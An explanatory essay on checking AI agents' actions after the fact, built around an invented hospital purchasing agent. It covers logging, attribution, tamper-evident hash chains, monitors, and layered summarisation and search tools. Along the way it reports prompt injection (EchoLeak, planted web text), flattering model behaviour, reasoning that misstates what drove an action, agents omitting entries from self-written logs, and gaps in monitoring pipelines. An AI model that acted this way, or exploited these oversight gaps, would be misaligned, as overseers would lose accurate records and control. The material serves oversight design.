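# Monitoring Advanced AI Systems So That People Can Check Afterwards What They Did

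## What does it mean to check an AI system's work afterwards?

Retrospective oversight of an AI system means checking its actions after it has taken them, rather than approving them beforehand or watching them live. It resembles auditing a company's accounts or investigating a train crash. For AI, it matters mostly because of agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as software, accounts or websites. A chatbot's mistake is a wrong sentence on a screen, but an agent may already have sent that sentence to a customer or paid an invoice based on it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, notes that "agent" has no agreed definition and defines agents similarly, as AI systems with tools that let them take actions.

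An invented hospital group uses AI agents to place 10,000 orders a day for supplies such as gloves, drugs and bed linen. Its board has told the agents to buy cheaply, use only approved suppliers and share no patient data. On average, one order a day breaks the supplier rule. The board is the decision-maker, meaning the person or body whose objectives the system should serve, and like most decision-makers it has no AI specialists. The order that breaks the rule is a violation, meaning an action that breaks an objective or limit the decision-maker set. It is a violation even if the goods arrive early and cost less than usual.

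Anyone who wants to find that order needs records. A run is one agent's work on one task from start to finish, such as restocking surgical gloves at one hospital. The transcript is the stored record of that run, with the agent's messages, its tool use and the results. It often also contains the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts or answers. A log is a time-ordered record of events, which may come from the agent's own software or from a system the agent interacts with, such as the hospital's ordering system. Researchers often call the transcript a "log" as well. According to *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), logs typically include timestamps, model names and task descriptions, and for agents sometimes file operations and network requests. An audit trail is a set of linked logs from which a reader can reconstruct a sequence of actions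 and the authority for each. In an audit, someone who did not do the work compares records and systems with stated criteria.

### Before, during and after

With approval beforehand, the agent proposes an action and waits for a person to approve or reject it. In principle, this can prevent any harm, but it delays the agent's work and takes up people's attention. If a clerk needs 30 seconds per order, reviewing the hospital's 10,000 daily orders takes 83 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than ten people.

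People would probably not check an AI system's work very well. Some of the most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of the individual permission requests they see. Most of those requests are presumably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers stopped it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

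These figures call for some caution, because Anthropic published them while making the automated check its default, and because the testers had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, which may have made them careless. Still, the direction of the results fits *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), which warns that review gets worse when requests come too often or under time pressure. If the hospital's clerks did as well as the average tester, they would stop about one bad order a week and approve six. At 30 seconds an order, each clerk would get past their fiftieth request within the first half hour of a shift. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of plans when the agent shows them a whole plan for approval, which suggests that people are not simply lazy. They seem to look harder when they can form a view on the question.

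Watching the agent while it works removes the pauses for approval. A person follows along and interrupts when something looks wrong, which can save the rest of the run but not the steps already taken. Users of Anthropic's programming agent tend to shift toward this approach as they gain experience. In Anthropic's data, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users still pay attention, since they interrupt in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

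That works for one programmer with a few agents, but the hospital places an order every nine seconds, day and night, and many runs overlap. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes what a live overseer has to follow: reasoning text, tool choices, changes of plan and exchanges between agents, all dense and arriving faster than anyone can read. The paper also cites an older finding from automation research that people who rarely need to intervene lose the skill and situational awareness that intervening requires.

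Reviewing actions afterwards lets the agents work at full speed, and it lets the reviewer choose what to read, in what order and with whose help. The review comes too late to prevent the action, but people can use what they find to undo the damage, compensate for it or stop the next case. It also takes a lot of work. The headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gives some idea of the effort one review can take, in that case a search for models that had reached the open internet.

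### Why the human part moves to the end

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, citing a September post by Anthropic, reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Over the month they made more than a billion decisions, or about 370 every second, which is too many for any staff to approve.

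At Anthropic, an automated monitor checks every action before it happens and blocks about one in 47,000. A separate system goes through the activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the flagged transcripts are one or two in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. Through this channel, people therefore see perhaps one transcript in every one to two million, and only after the automated checks.

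The reasons for checking an AI system's work afterwards are partly economic. The legal paper *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that close oversight, even where it is possible, can undermine the reason for using agents, which is that they work on their own. If a hospital pays ten people to approve an agent's orders, it may gain little over having them place the orders themselves.

Mitchell and colleagues think that checking afterwards is the wrong approach. They argue that reviewing outputs does not reliably catch AI systems' errors and that testing before deployment cannot cover every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, so somebody has to assess the agent's conduct while it is working. Their point about outputs seems right, but it is an argument against looking only at results. A reviewer with the transcript and the supplier list has much more to go on than one who sees only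 that the gloves arrived. Given how Mitchell and colleagues describe the live stream, it is also hard to believe that a person watching it would do better, at least without the redesigned tools and staff rotations they recommend.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) makes a different criticism: intervening on each action destroys the autonomy that people wanted, while intervening on overall patterns comes too late for harms whose pattern shows only in hindsight. The remedy it explores is to set limits before the agent starts. For example, the hospital's ordering software could refuse any supplier not on the approved list. The board should install such a block, but an approved online marketplace might pass some orders on to sellers that nobody at the hospital has vetted. The block would let those orders through because the marketplace is on the list. By reviewing orders afterwards,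 the hospital can find cases that nobody thought to forbid and then write a better block.

### Harm that can be undone and harm that cannot

How much the hospital loses by checking late depends on the kind of violation. It can cancel the glove order before dispatch or return the gloves afterwards. If an agent tries to speed up a delivery by putting a patient's name and diagnosis in a message to the supplier, the hospital can ask the supplier to delete the message, but someone may already have read it.

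*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) draws a similar line. Its examples of irreversible actions include emails to third parties, financial transactions and changes to live databases, and it concludes that retrospective oversight alone is not enough where such actions would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It proposes holding only the risky action and the steps that depend on its result, while everything else continues. The hospital could hold outgoing messages that contain text from patient files and let glove orders through. The hold has to come before the message is sent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls it "notification rather than control" when an agent asks after it has committed itself to something irreversible.

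Irreversible actions may be a small share of the total. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, Claude classified 0.8% of nearly a million tool uses by customers' agents as irreversible. Claude did not see what happened after the actions, and about half of the sample was software work, so the figure may not apply to hospital purchasing. Even at that rate, 10,000 actions would include 80 irreversible ones.

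Some harms also become harder to undo as time passes. The glove order is easy to cancel until the van leaves, but hard to reverse once a ward has opened the boxes. This is one reason delays matter so much in real incidents.

### What happened, why, and whether it broke an objective

A reviewer who opens the record of the bad glove order may be asking any of these, and they need different evidence.

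Establishing what happened is the easiest part. The ordering system's log shows the supplier, item, price and time to the minute, and the supplier's records can confirm them.

It is harder to establish why the agent ordered from an unapproved supplier. Perhaps every approved supplier was out of stock, the agent was using last year's list, or a web page contained text planted to steer agents towards a particular seller. The chain of thought is often the best lead because, according to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), intent frequently appears there before it shows in the agent's actions. But Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which an agent's stated reasoning did not match what had driven its actions, so a reviewer who is certain that the order went out at 10:42 may still have only a plausible explanation for it.

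Whether the order broke an objective depends on how the board wrote the rule, not on what caused the order. The supplier rule is written fairly well, because the reviewer can get a yes-or-no answer by checking the list of approved suppliers as it stood on the day of the order.

If a hospital's board tells a purchasing agent to "buy cheaply", a reviewer can't tell whether the agent complied, even with a perfect record of an order for gloves at 4.10 euros a box. The instruction could mean cheaper than last month, cheaper than the list price, or cheaper than a worse glove. The board could instead require agents to pay no more than 5% above the lowest price that any approved supplier offered for the same item that day. A reviewer could check that if somebody saved all of that day's offers, including the ones the agent turned down. The wording of an objective therefore determines what the hospital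 must record. If the board tightens the wording a year later, the old records will not contain the offers needed for the comparison.

The rule "share no patient data" is ambiguous. An order for a rare drug, addressed to a ward where one patient has the matching disease, contains no name but identifies that patient to anyone who knows the ward. The board may allow or forbid such orders, but it has to decide beforehand, because a reviewer who decides afterwards is holding the agent to a rule that did not exist when it acted.

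### From action to correction

An international scientific exchange on AI safety in Singapore in 2026 produced ten principles for managing agents. One of them, auditability, is that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both while it works and afterwards. Who counts as authorised depends partly on legal duties. A separate principle, legibility, is that people should also be able to understand what they have reconstructed. It makes sense to keep the two separate, because a hospital could have flawless logs that no member of its board can follow.

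A sound and understandable record is only part of what the hospital needs. Each action has to leave a record. Someone or something has to condense thousands of records into a summary, because the board will not read 10,000 orders a day. A person has to judge from the summary whether anything went wrong, and then somebody has to correct it. If any of these steps fails, the check fails. If recording, summarising, judging and correcting each work nine times in ten, independently of one another, the hospital deals properly with only about two violations in three.

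*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI policy research institute GovAI, describes how AI companies check the work of their internal agents afterwards. AI models called monitors read the agents' transcripts and flag suspicious ones, and human reviewers then judge the flagged cases and decide how to respond. Companies test the monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions. GovAI found that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how many of them reach a human reviewer. Later filters can discard a transcript that the monitor rightly flagged, so a monitor can score well even if no person sees the case.

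Correction can go wrong even when a person sees the violation. If the hospital's reviewer finds the glove order, cancels it and closes the file, the marketplace will go on passing orders to unvetted sellers, and there will be another violation the next day. To prevent that, the reviewer has to find out why the order went out and get someone with authority over the ordering software to change it.

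## What has to be recorded, and how can a reviewer know the record is sound?

To find out why the glove order went to an unvetted seller, the hospital's reviewer depends on what someone chose to record before the order was placed. Agents have an advantage over human staff here because developers can design them to produce detailed records of their activities automatically, as *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out. But the same article finds that visibility into agents is limited in practice. A record can fail the reviewer by omitting information she needs or by containing something false.

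### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) propose three measures to show outsiders what agents do. An agent identifier marks an agent's output to show that an AI agent is involved, and sometimes which one. Real-time monitoring uses software to check an agent's activity as it happens and flag or block some of it. An activity log stores certain inputs and outputs for later.

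The identifier on a request to an ordering system can be a short line in the request's header. It may show only that some agent placed the order, or it may identify the particular agent. A reviewer needs the second kind. Chan and colleagues would also attach an "agent card" to the identifier, with test results for the underlying system, the agent's own tools and permissions, and the people and companies behind it. A regulator who hears that an agent is running a payment scam could use the identifier on a payment to find the card, and the card to find the company that runs the agent, which can investigate or shut it down.

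Monitoring can work without storing anything. A messaging app can filter out abusive messages without keeping a copy of the chats, and some cloud companies sell language models on similar terms. A hospital could therefore have excellent monitoring and no record to read the next day. Monitoring also catches only the problems that software can recognise at the time, and the glove order was not one of them. With a log, the reviewer can go back to the order once somebody has discovered that the marketplace passes orders on to other sellers.

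### What an investigator would ask for

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, worked out what to record by starting from the possible causes of an incident. Some lie in how developers built the system. Others lie in its circumstances, such as an unclear task or a web page with planted instructions. The remaining causes are visible errors in the agent's conduct, for example overlooking an input, which they call "cognitive" without claiming that agents have human-like minds. They then asked what information would confirm or rule out each cause, and arrived at this list:

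- **Activity logs:** the standing instructions for every run (the "system prompt"), the user's request, outside material such as web pages, the model's reasoning text, its responses and actions, and the inputs and outputs of the surrounding software. Each entry needs a time and identifiers.
- **System documentation and access:** the exact model and system version, its settings, how developers trained it, and a log of changes for each new version. After a severe incident, investigators may also need access to the system itself so that they can rerun what happened.
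- **Tool information:** which tools the agent had, in which version, what it could do with them, how it got access, what errors occurred, and the state of the tool before, during and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart.

Ezell and colleagues give a good example of why change logs matter. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, which then became overly flattering. The company said that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem in combination. An investigator who knew only the model's name could not have formed that hypothesis without a record of the changes.

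Much of the list is sensitive, so Ezell and colleagues separate what belongs in an incident report from what a company should only keep on file. The report can contain redacted logs, the version and a basic description of the tools. The company should keep the complete logs and give them to investigators on request.

A case study of EchoLeak, a weakness in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how much a reviewer can learn from public information. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the problem. The public advisories are enough to establish that the software around the model failed to filter the email and failed to stop the answer. An investigator also needs the email, the intermediate prompts and the reasoning text to tell whether the model mistook the hidden text for a request from its user,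 or identified it as malicious and complied anyway. Those two faults might need different repairs.

### The record of one order

A reasonably full record of the glove order might look like the following. The entries are invented, and each would also include an order number and a time.

| Field | Entry for the glove order | Question that goes unanswered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Purchasing agent 14, run 3307 | Which agent placed the order, and what else did it buy that day? |
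| Person in whose name it acted | Head of supplies, North Hospital | Who answers for the order and can change the agent's set-up? |
| Authority | Orders up to 2,000 euros, approved suppliers only | Was the agent allowed to place this order? |
| Inputs seen | Stock count of 40 boxes; supplier list of 1 June; the marketplace's offer page | Was the list out of date, was everyone else out of stock, or did a web page steer the agent? |
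| Tool called | Ordering system: 200 boxes at 4.10 euros from the marketplace | What exactly did the agent request? |
| Result | Marketplace confirms at 10:43 and names an outside seller | Did the order go through, and who is supplying the gloves? |
| Model version | The version installed on 28 May | Did the problem start with an update, and do other agents share it? |
| Instructions in force | Instruction text no. 12, with the board's three rules | Which rules applied at 10:42? |

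The fields are much more useful together. A reviewer who had the instructions and the result but not the inputs would see that a rule was broken, and might well conclude that the agent had ignored it. With the inputs, she can see that the supplier list included the marketplace and that the outside seller's name appeared only in the confirmation, after the order was placed. The fault is therefore in the list, and retraining or replacing the agent would not fix it.

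The inputs are probably the hardest field to record, because the agent's software has to save them as they were when the agent read them. A link to the marketplace's page is not enough, since the page may show different offers an hour later.

It also matters when the software writes the entry. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for agent records. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. This draft is an individual proposal by an author at a security company, not a standard. For high-risk systems, Sharif proposes two entries for any action that changes something outside the agent: one beforehand with the decision to allow it, and one afterwards with the outcome. If the hospital's software writes its only entry after the order, the words "supplier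 checked" don't show that the check happened in time to stop the order.

### When agents pass work to other agents

Attribution means establishing which agent, and which person or organisation behind it, caused an action. Inside one organisation, this mostly depends on well-managed user accounts. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report by Gradient Institute for the Australian industry department, recommend giving every agent a persistent identifier linked to a named owner, and not letting agents share logins or use employees' logins. If forty of the hospital's agents use one account called "purchasing", a reviewer can't tell from the ordering system's log alone which of them placed an order.

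Records are harder to review when agents delegate. Reid and colleagues describe the "confused deputy", an agent that carries out a request from another agent that had no permission to do the task itself. Suppose a ward's stock-counting agent may not buy anything, but it asks the purchasing agent for 200 boxes of gloves and the purchasing agent orders them. The purchasing agent's log shows an authorised agent placing an ordinary order. A reviewer can find the problem only if the log also records who asked and under what authority. Sharif's format has an entry for such handovers, which records the identity of the receiving agent, a fingerprint of the task and any limits on it. If an agent's work splits into parallel branches, the entry also points to the separate record of each branch.

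Records kept by different organisations may not link up, which Reid and colleagues call a broken attribution chain. The hospital's log ends with the marketplace accepting the order, and the outside seller's log begins with an order from the marketplace. If the marketplace's agent gave the order a new number, nobody can show that the two entries concern the same gloves, even when both logs are complete and accurate.

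As remedies, they suggest a shared identity system in which any participant can check who stands behind an agent, a shared tamper-evident log, and signatures. A signature is a cryptographic mark on a record that anyone can check but nobody can make without the signer's secret key. They caution that a signature shows that a participant committed itself to the record's accuracy, not that the event happened. Still, a marketplace that has signed one account of an order can't easily present a different one later.

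All of this depends on an agreement between the organisations. The hospital can require record-keeping in its contract with the marketplace, but it has no contract with a seller it has never heard of, so the marketplace would have to impose the same duties on its sellers.

### What systems record at present

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed the research on agent logs in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*. They found 117 candidate papers in digital libraries and major conferences, then filtered them for relevance and detail and added some recent ones by hand to arrive at 90 core studies. They compared the studies that deal with logging itself on ten criteria, covering where in the system the logging happens, what it captures and how.

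Logs commonly include inputs, results and technical data such as timing and cost. They include reasoning and permissions less often, because the software doesn't produce these in normal operation and somebody has to add them deliberately. Logs also record links between agents inconsistently, so a log can describe each agent in great detail without showing how one agent's action led to another's. Most of the systems log from inside the agent's own software. A smaller group records at the point where the agent's requests reach outside tools, and only a few do both.

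The survey covers 90 published studies, many of them describing prototypes, and fewer than twenty are about logging itself. It is decent evidence of what developers find easy and hard, but weaker on what companies use in practice.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, looked at what the public can find out about systems that act on a user's behalf. They collected 46 research papers and 17 other items, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. A coder noted whether certain functions were clearly present, partly present, unclear or absent in each document. Traces of the agent's actions were clearly present in 37 of the 63 documents, the limits of the agent's authority in 17, privacy and surveillance concerns in 9, and a checker visibly independent of the agent in 4.

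One person coded the documents, and no second coder checked the judgments. The documents were chosen for their technical detail, so the sample is not representative, and a company may have controls that it doesn't publish. The low counts also leave out a large middle category of 38 documents that dealt with authority in part. Still, the two studies used different material, and both found that authority is covered less well than action. A reviewer at the hospital will therefore probably learn what the agent bought but may struggle to establish whether anyone had allowed it to.

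Companies' actual records may be worse than either study suggests. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security firm LevelBlue describes investigations into staff who used AI tools without approval. She says that on numerous occasions her team asked for logs and the organisation replied three days later that it couldn't find them, or had never stored them despite believing that it did. This is one practitioner's experience, her firm sells such investigations, and the companies that hire investigators are unlikely to be the best organised. The hospital can test its own records with little effort by picking an order from last month and trying to fill in the eight fields.

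### How long to keep records, and what that costs

Wityak adds that logs start being overwritten as soon as an incident happens. The firewall's records of connections to AI services are usually lost first, and they are often the best evidence of what data left the organization.

Companies that supply the models delete records too. Ezell and colleagues report that, as of August 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. The hospital therefore needs its own copy. If it relied on a supplier's 30-day copy and its board reviewed purchasing every three months, the records for two thirds of that period would be gone by the time the board met.

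Ezell and colleagues recommend storing complete logs for a default period and extending it when an investigation starts, with longer periods for riskier uses such as agents that can make purchases from a user's account. Chan and colleagues point out that some harms only show up across many cases or long after the event. An agent that screens job applicants may be biased in a way that nobody can see until it has made hundreds of hires, and by then the company may have replaced it with another agent. The old agent's logs therefore have to be kept after it is replaced, and somebody has to be able to combine them with the new agent's logs. Where the law sets a minimum period, logs may still need to be kept for longer.

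Storage is cheap for an organisation of the hospital's size. Sharif estimates that 10,000 records a day take up 10 to 20 megabytes. His worked example uses six records for one payment, so 10,000 orders a day might need 60,000 records, or 22 to 44 gigabytes a year, which fits on a memory stick. His records mostly contain fingerprints of the content, not the content itself. If the hospital also saved one megabyte of pages and reasoning text per order, it would need about 3.7 terabytes a year, or roughly one hard disk. Anthropic's figures imply 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. At one megabyte each, these would fill 50 to 100 terabytes a week, and cost would become a stronger reason to keep less.

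### The privacy objection

Privacy is the better argument for keeping less information. Chan and colleagues argue that if agents take over much of what people do, information about the agents may amount to information about the people. Agents may also be easier to watch than humans, because one company runs many of them and sees all their inputs and outputs. A government or the company itself could abuse that. Shi and DiFranzo add that rich logs can expose employees' conduct, passwords and private records to developers or auditors who have no need to see them.

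The hospital cannot avoid the conflict. The reviewer needs to see an agent's message to a supplier to check that it doesn't include a patient's name, so a log complete enough to prove a leak of patient data also contains patient data.

Chan and colleagues reply that the amount of recording should depend on the activity's risk, and that storing a record does not mean letting everybody read it. Access can be limited by detail, to totals, records without names, or records with names. It can also be limited by quantity, with a reader seeing everything, only the results of approved searches, or single records after giving a compelling reason, perhaps to an outside adjudicator. Chan and colleagues also mention data trusts, in which users or their representatives make decisions about the data. Shi and DiFranzo propose showing different readers different views of the same record, all tied to one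 action number. The hospital's auditor would see permissions and versions, while a patient whose name went to a supplier would see that message, who is responsible and how to get a correction.

These are good replies to the worry about people reading the records. Collecting the records is still dangerous, because a burglar or a future management can ignore today's access rules. The only complete protection is not to collect them, but a drug order that could harm a patient seems too important to leave unrecorded. For the glove order, the hospital could probably delete the reasoning text after a few months and keep the eight fields.

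Sharif proposes keeping sensitive content out of the audit trail. His records hold only a fingerprint of each input and output, and any content the organisation keeps goes in a separate system with stricter access. This helps, but his claim that nobody can recover the original data from the fingerprint is too strong. If the fingerprinted text is only a patient's name, anyone with a list of patients can fingerprint every name and look for a match.

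### How a reviewer can detect later changes

The fingerprints come from a hash function, a calculation that turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, called its hash. Changing one character produces a completely different hash. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to construct two texts with the same hash. Sharif's draft uses SHA-256, a common hash function whose hashes are usually written as 64 characters.

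A hash chain uses this to make a log tamper-evident, so that readers can detect later changes even if nothing prevents them. The software calculates a hash for each new record from the record itself and the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), r_i)

Here r_i is record number i, h_i is its hash, H is the hash function, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. Each hash is an input to the next, so the latest hash depends on every record so far. The organisation then deposits the latest hash with an outside party, such as its auditor.

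Take three entries from the glove order, with invented hashes of four characters to keep them readable:

| i | Record r_i | Calculation | Hash h_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:41, agent 14 reads the supplier list | H(h_0, r_1) | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:42, agent 14 orders 200 boxes from the marketplace | H(7c1e, r_2) | 94ab |
| 3 | 10:43, marketplace confirms and names the seller | H(94ab, r_3) | 2f60 |

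The hospital sends 2f60 to its auditor, who files it with the date. The auditor learns nothing about gloves or patients from those four characters.

A year later a reviewer opens the log, and the second record reads 20 boxes. She recalculates the chain. The first hash is again 7c1e, but the second is now b05d, which changes the third to 61f3. The auditor has 2f60 on file, so the log has changed since the hospital gave the auditor that hash. If the hospital also kept the intermediate hashes, she can see that the mismatch starts at the second record. She can't tell who changed it or why. It may have been an accident, since Sharif lists crashes and storage faults among the causes of a broken chain.

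The lodged copy is essential because without it the reviewer could confirm only that the log is consistent with itself. How often the hospital lodges a hash also matters, because the auditor can vouch only for what came before the latest one. At one hash an hour, up to about 400 orders are unprotected until the next hash. The calculations take only two minutes a day for 60,000 records, at Sharif's estimate of two milliseconds per signed record.

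Privacy law may require the hospital to erase a record that contains personal data, but erasing it breaks the chain. Sharif's solution is to replace the record with a marker that contains the reason for the deletion and the old record's hash, so that the rest of the chain can still be checked. The reviewer can see that a record existed, but has to trust the stated reason for its deletion.

If the recalculated hash matches the lodged one, the reviewer can be confident that nobody has changed, removed or reordered the records since the hospital lodged the hash. The match doesn't show that the records were true when the software wrote them. If an agent logged "approved supplier" for a seller that nobody had approved, the chain preserves that error. The match also doesn't show that the log is complete, because an order that never entered the log has no hash.

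### Why separate records help

Both gaps are worst when an agent writes its own log, since it could omit or misstate something without anyone outside noticing. Sharif accepts this only for systems with low security requirements. Otherwise he wants a separate component to write the record, such as a gateway that every request must pass through. He thinks such a component has no incentive to leave anything out, but that depends on who runs it. A gateway run by the purchasing department may be independent of the agent but not of the department, which would like its figures to look good. Elsewhere in the draft he is stricter, and suggests having someone other than the agent's operator, such as a compliance team or an outside auditor, keep a second, append-only copy of the log, and comparing the two copies every hour or every day.

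Neither a hash chain nor a second copy of the log can reveal an order that the gateway never recorded. To find one, the hospital needs records made independently of the gateway. Chan and colleagues note that the company running an agent can log how a tool affected the agent, while the company providing the tool can log what the agent did with it. The hospital's suppliers send invoices, its bank records payments and its warehouse counts the boxes that arrive. If the log shows 10,000 orders for a day and the suppliers invoice 10,003, the reviewer has three orders to look for.

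Comparing records works best when the parties have different interests. A supplier that wants to be paid will send an invoice, so invoices are a good test of whether the log is complete. The marketplace has no such reason to disclose that it passed the glove order to an unvetted seller, so the delivery note in the warehouse may be better evidence of that than the marketplace's signed log.

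## How can millions of actions be condensed into a report someone can read?

Even with reliable records, the hospital has far too much to read. If the transcript of each order runs to 5,000 words, one day's 10,000 orders produce 50 million words. A person reading day and night would need more than four months. The hospital therefore leaves most of the reading to reviewing models, which are AI models that read, search or summarise the records of other AI systems. They can summarise the transcripts and then summarise those summaries, sort similar runs into groups, or search every transcript for the answer to a question. Each method leaves something out and can easily miss the hospital's one bad order.

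### Summaries of summaries

In 2021 OpenAI trained a model to summarise whole books by summarising short passages, then summarising those summaries until only one was left. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues explain in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* how Anthropic adapted this idea to look for misuse by customers who let Claude operate a computer. Some of that misuse doesn't show in any single exchange. A request to click a button on a website could come from someone testing the site or from a click farm that earns money from fake ad clicks, and a filter that scores each request separately can't distinguish the two.

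In Anthropic's system, a model first reads one exchange at a time, including any images, and summarizes it. This reduces up to several hundred thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process, to a few hundred. Every summary covers what the user wanted, what happened in the real world as a result, and details such as the language. Because the summaries are short, a model can then read hundreds of them together, usually all those for one user, and write a report on the kinds of use it found and the harm they might do. The report cites representative exchanges so that a person can check the originals.

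Staff can't tell from a stack of such reports which users to look at first. Anthropic therefore added descriptions and examples of several levels of harm to the model's instructions, and the model assigns each case a level. Anthropic also instructed the model to flag obviously harmful behaviour that nobody had thought to list. This worked at least once, when the system flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives.

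The hospital would need one more layer. If every order is a separate run and every run summary is 300 words long, the summaries for one day come to three million words. A model could read the summaries in batches of 200, write a report on each batch, and then condense the 50 reports into one page for the board.

Reviewing orders in batches can reveal patterns that don't show up in any single order. The purchasing agent may spend up to 2,000 euros on an order, and 200 boxes of gloves cost 820 euros. If it places three such orders in an hour, it spends 2,460 euros without any order exceeding the limit. A model that reads all of one agent's orders together could detect this. If three different agents placed the orders, the model would detect it only if somebody had sorted the batches by supplier or by ward, so the choice of batches partly determines what the report can show.

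The most serious losses of information happen in the lowest layer of summaries. A run summary might read: "Ordered 200 boxes of gloves from the approved marketplace. Order confirmed." Both sentences are true, but they omit the name of the outside seller, which is the only sign of a violation. The models that write the higher layers never receive the transcript, so they can't restore the name.

Members of Anthropic's safeguards team tested the lowest layer by comparing summaries with the original exchanges. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, for someone to decide whether an exchange was harmful. At those rates, 400 of the hospital's 10,000 run summaries would be seriously inaccurate every day, and 200 would lack something important. The summary covering the bad order may be more likely than average to be one of those 200, because what makes the order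 bad is a detail that routine orders don't have. However, the test used summaries from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and current models probably do better.

Sumers and colleagues also call the second-layer reports highly reliable, but the evidence is weaker. Reviewers first read the report on a user. They opened the exchanges it cited, and a random sample of others, only if they agreed that the report pointed to a possible violation. This is a good way to find reports that wrongly accuse a user, but it can't find users whose violations the report left out, because nobody opened their exchanges.

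### Sorting runs into groups

Layered summaries work best when somebody already knows which runs belong together, such as all the runs of one user. Clio, a system that Anthropic introduced in December 2024, finds the groups itself. Anthropic built it to learn what people use Claude for without having its staff read their conversations. It works as follows:

1. Claude reads each conversation and extracts certain attributes, such as the task that the user wanted done. Ordinary software adds others, such as the number of messages.
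2. A second model turns each description of a task into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the conversations into clusters. It looks for a set number of centre points that make the total squared distance between the conversations and their nearest centres as small as possible.
3. Claude reads a sample of conversations from each cluster, together with similar ones from outside it, and writes a name and a short description that fit the cluster but not its neighbours.
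4. Claude combines the clusters into broader ones and names those too, until an analyst can start from a short list of headings and work down to the details.

Several of these steps protect privacy. Claude is instructed to leave private details out of both the attributes and the descriptions. Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few users. Finally, Claude checks the descriptions and removes those that could still identify somebody.

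To test Clio, Anthropic generated about 20,000 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio estimated how common each topic was with 94% accuracy. It has also helped to find abuse, including a network of accounts that used similarly worded requests to produce spam for search engines, although no single conversation looked like a violation.

The spam was visible because there was a lot of it, but the hospital's reviewer is looking for something rare, like the glove order. K-means puts every order into some cluster, however badly it fits, so the glove order would probably be grouped with several hundred ordinary ones under a description such as "restocking gloves". If it did form a tiny cluster of its own, the privacy threshold would remove it, because the threshold is meant to hide rare things. The accuracy test doesn't help her much either, since a system can estimate the common topics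 very well and still miss a topic with one conversation in it.

She would have a better chance with a month of orders, which contains about 30 violations, and a different attribute. If the model extracted the name of the company that actually ships the goods instead of the type of goods, the orders that the marketplace passed on to other sellers might form a visible group. But she would need to suspect that the seller matters before choosing that attribute.

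Clusters also make it hard to compare one month with the next, because the algorithm draws new boundaries each time it runs. Asking the same questions every time avoids this. For a report on the economic effects of AI, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer specific questions about anonymised transcripts from November 2025, including how much autonomy the user had given it and whether it had succeeded. Anthropic has since used a privacy-preserving method to analyse about 400,000 sessions with its programming agent, from about 235,000 people, to find out whether people without formal programming training can direct an agent through complex technical work.

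### Searching with a question

A reviewer who already suspects a particular problem can search the transcripts for it. Docent, a tool from the non-profit research lab Transluce, lets a user type a question in ordinary language, such as whether an agent ever worked around an error instead of reporting it. A model reads every transcript and returns the passages that match, and the tool can sort the matches into groups. Inspect Scout, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, is a similar tool for people who write code. The user writes a "scanner", which can be a plain text search or a question for a model, and runs it over a collection of transcripts. Scout then produces a table of answers with references to the messages they are based on. The user can also have people label some transcripts by hand and measure how often the scanner's answers match their labels.

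Researchers use both tools mainly to study how agents behave in tests, but the procedure would also suit the hospital. Its reviewer could ask a model whether any message to a supplier contains information about a patient. A model might catch disclosures that a text search for patients' names would miss, such as an order sending a rare drug to a ward where only one patient has the disease that drug treats.

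The results cover only what somebody asked about. A search for patient data won't turn up the glove order. The wording of the question also matters. "Did the agent order from an unapproved supplier?" would probably get the answer no, because the agent ordered from the marketplace, which is on the list. "Did any company that is not on the list ship the goods?" would get the right answer if the confirmation is in the transcript. Each new question also requires reading all the transcripts again. If a transcript is about 7,000 tokens long, one question about one day's orders means processing 70 million tokens, so a dozen standing questions are more practical for the hospital than several hundred.

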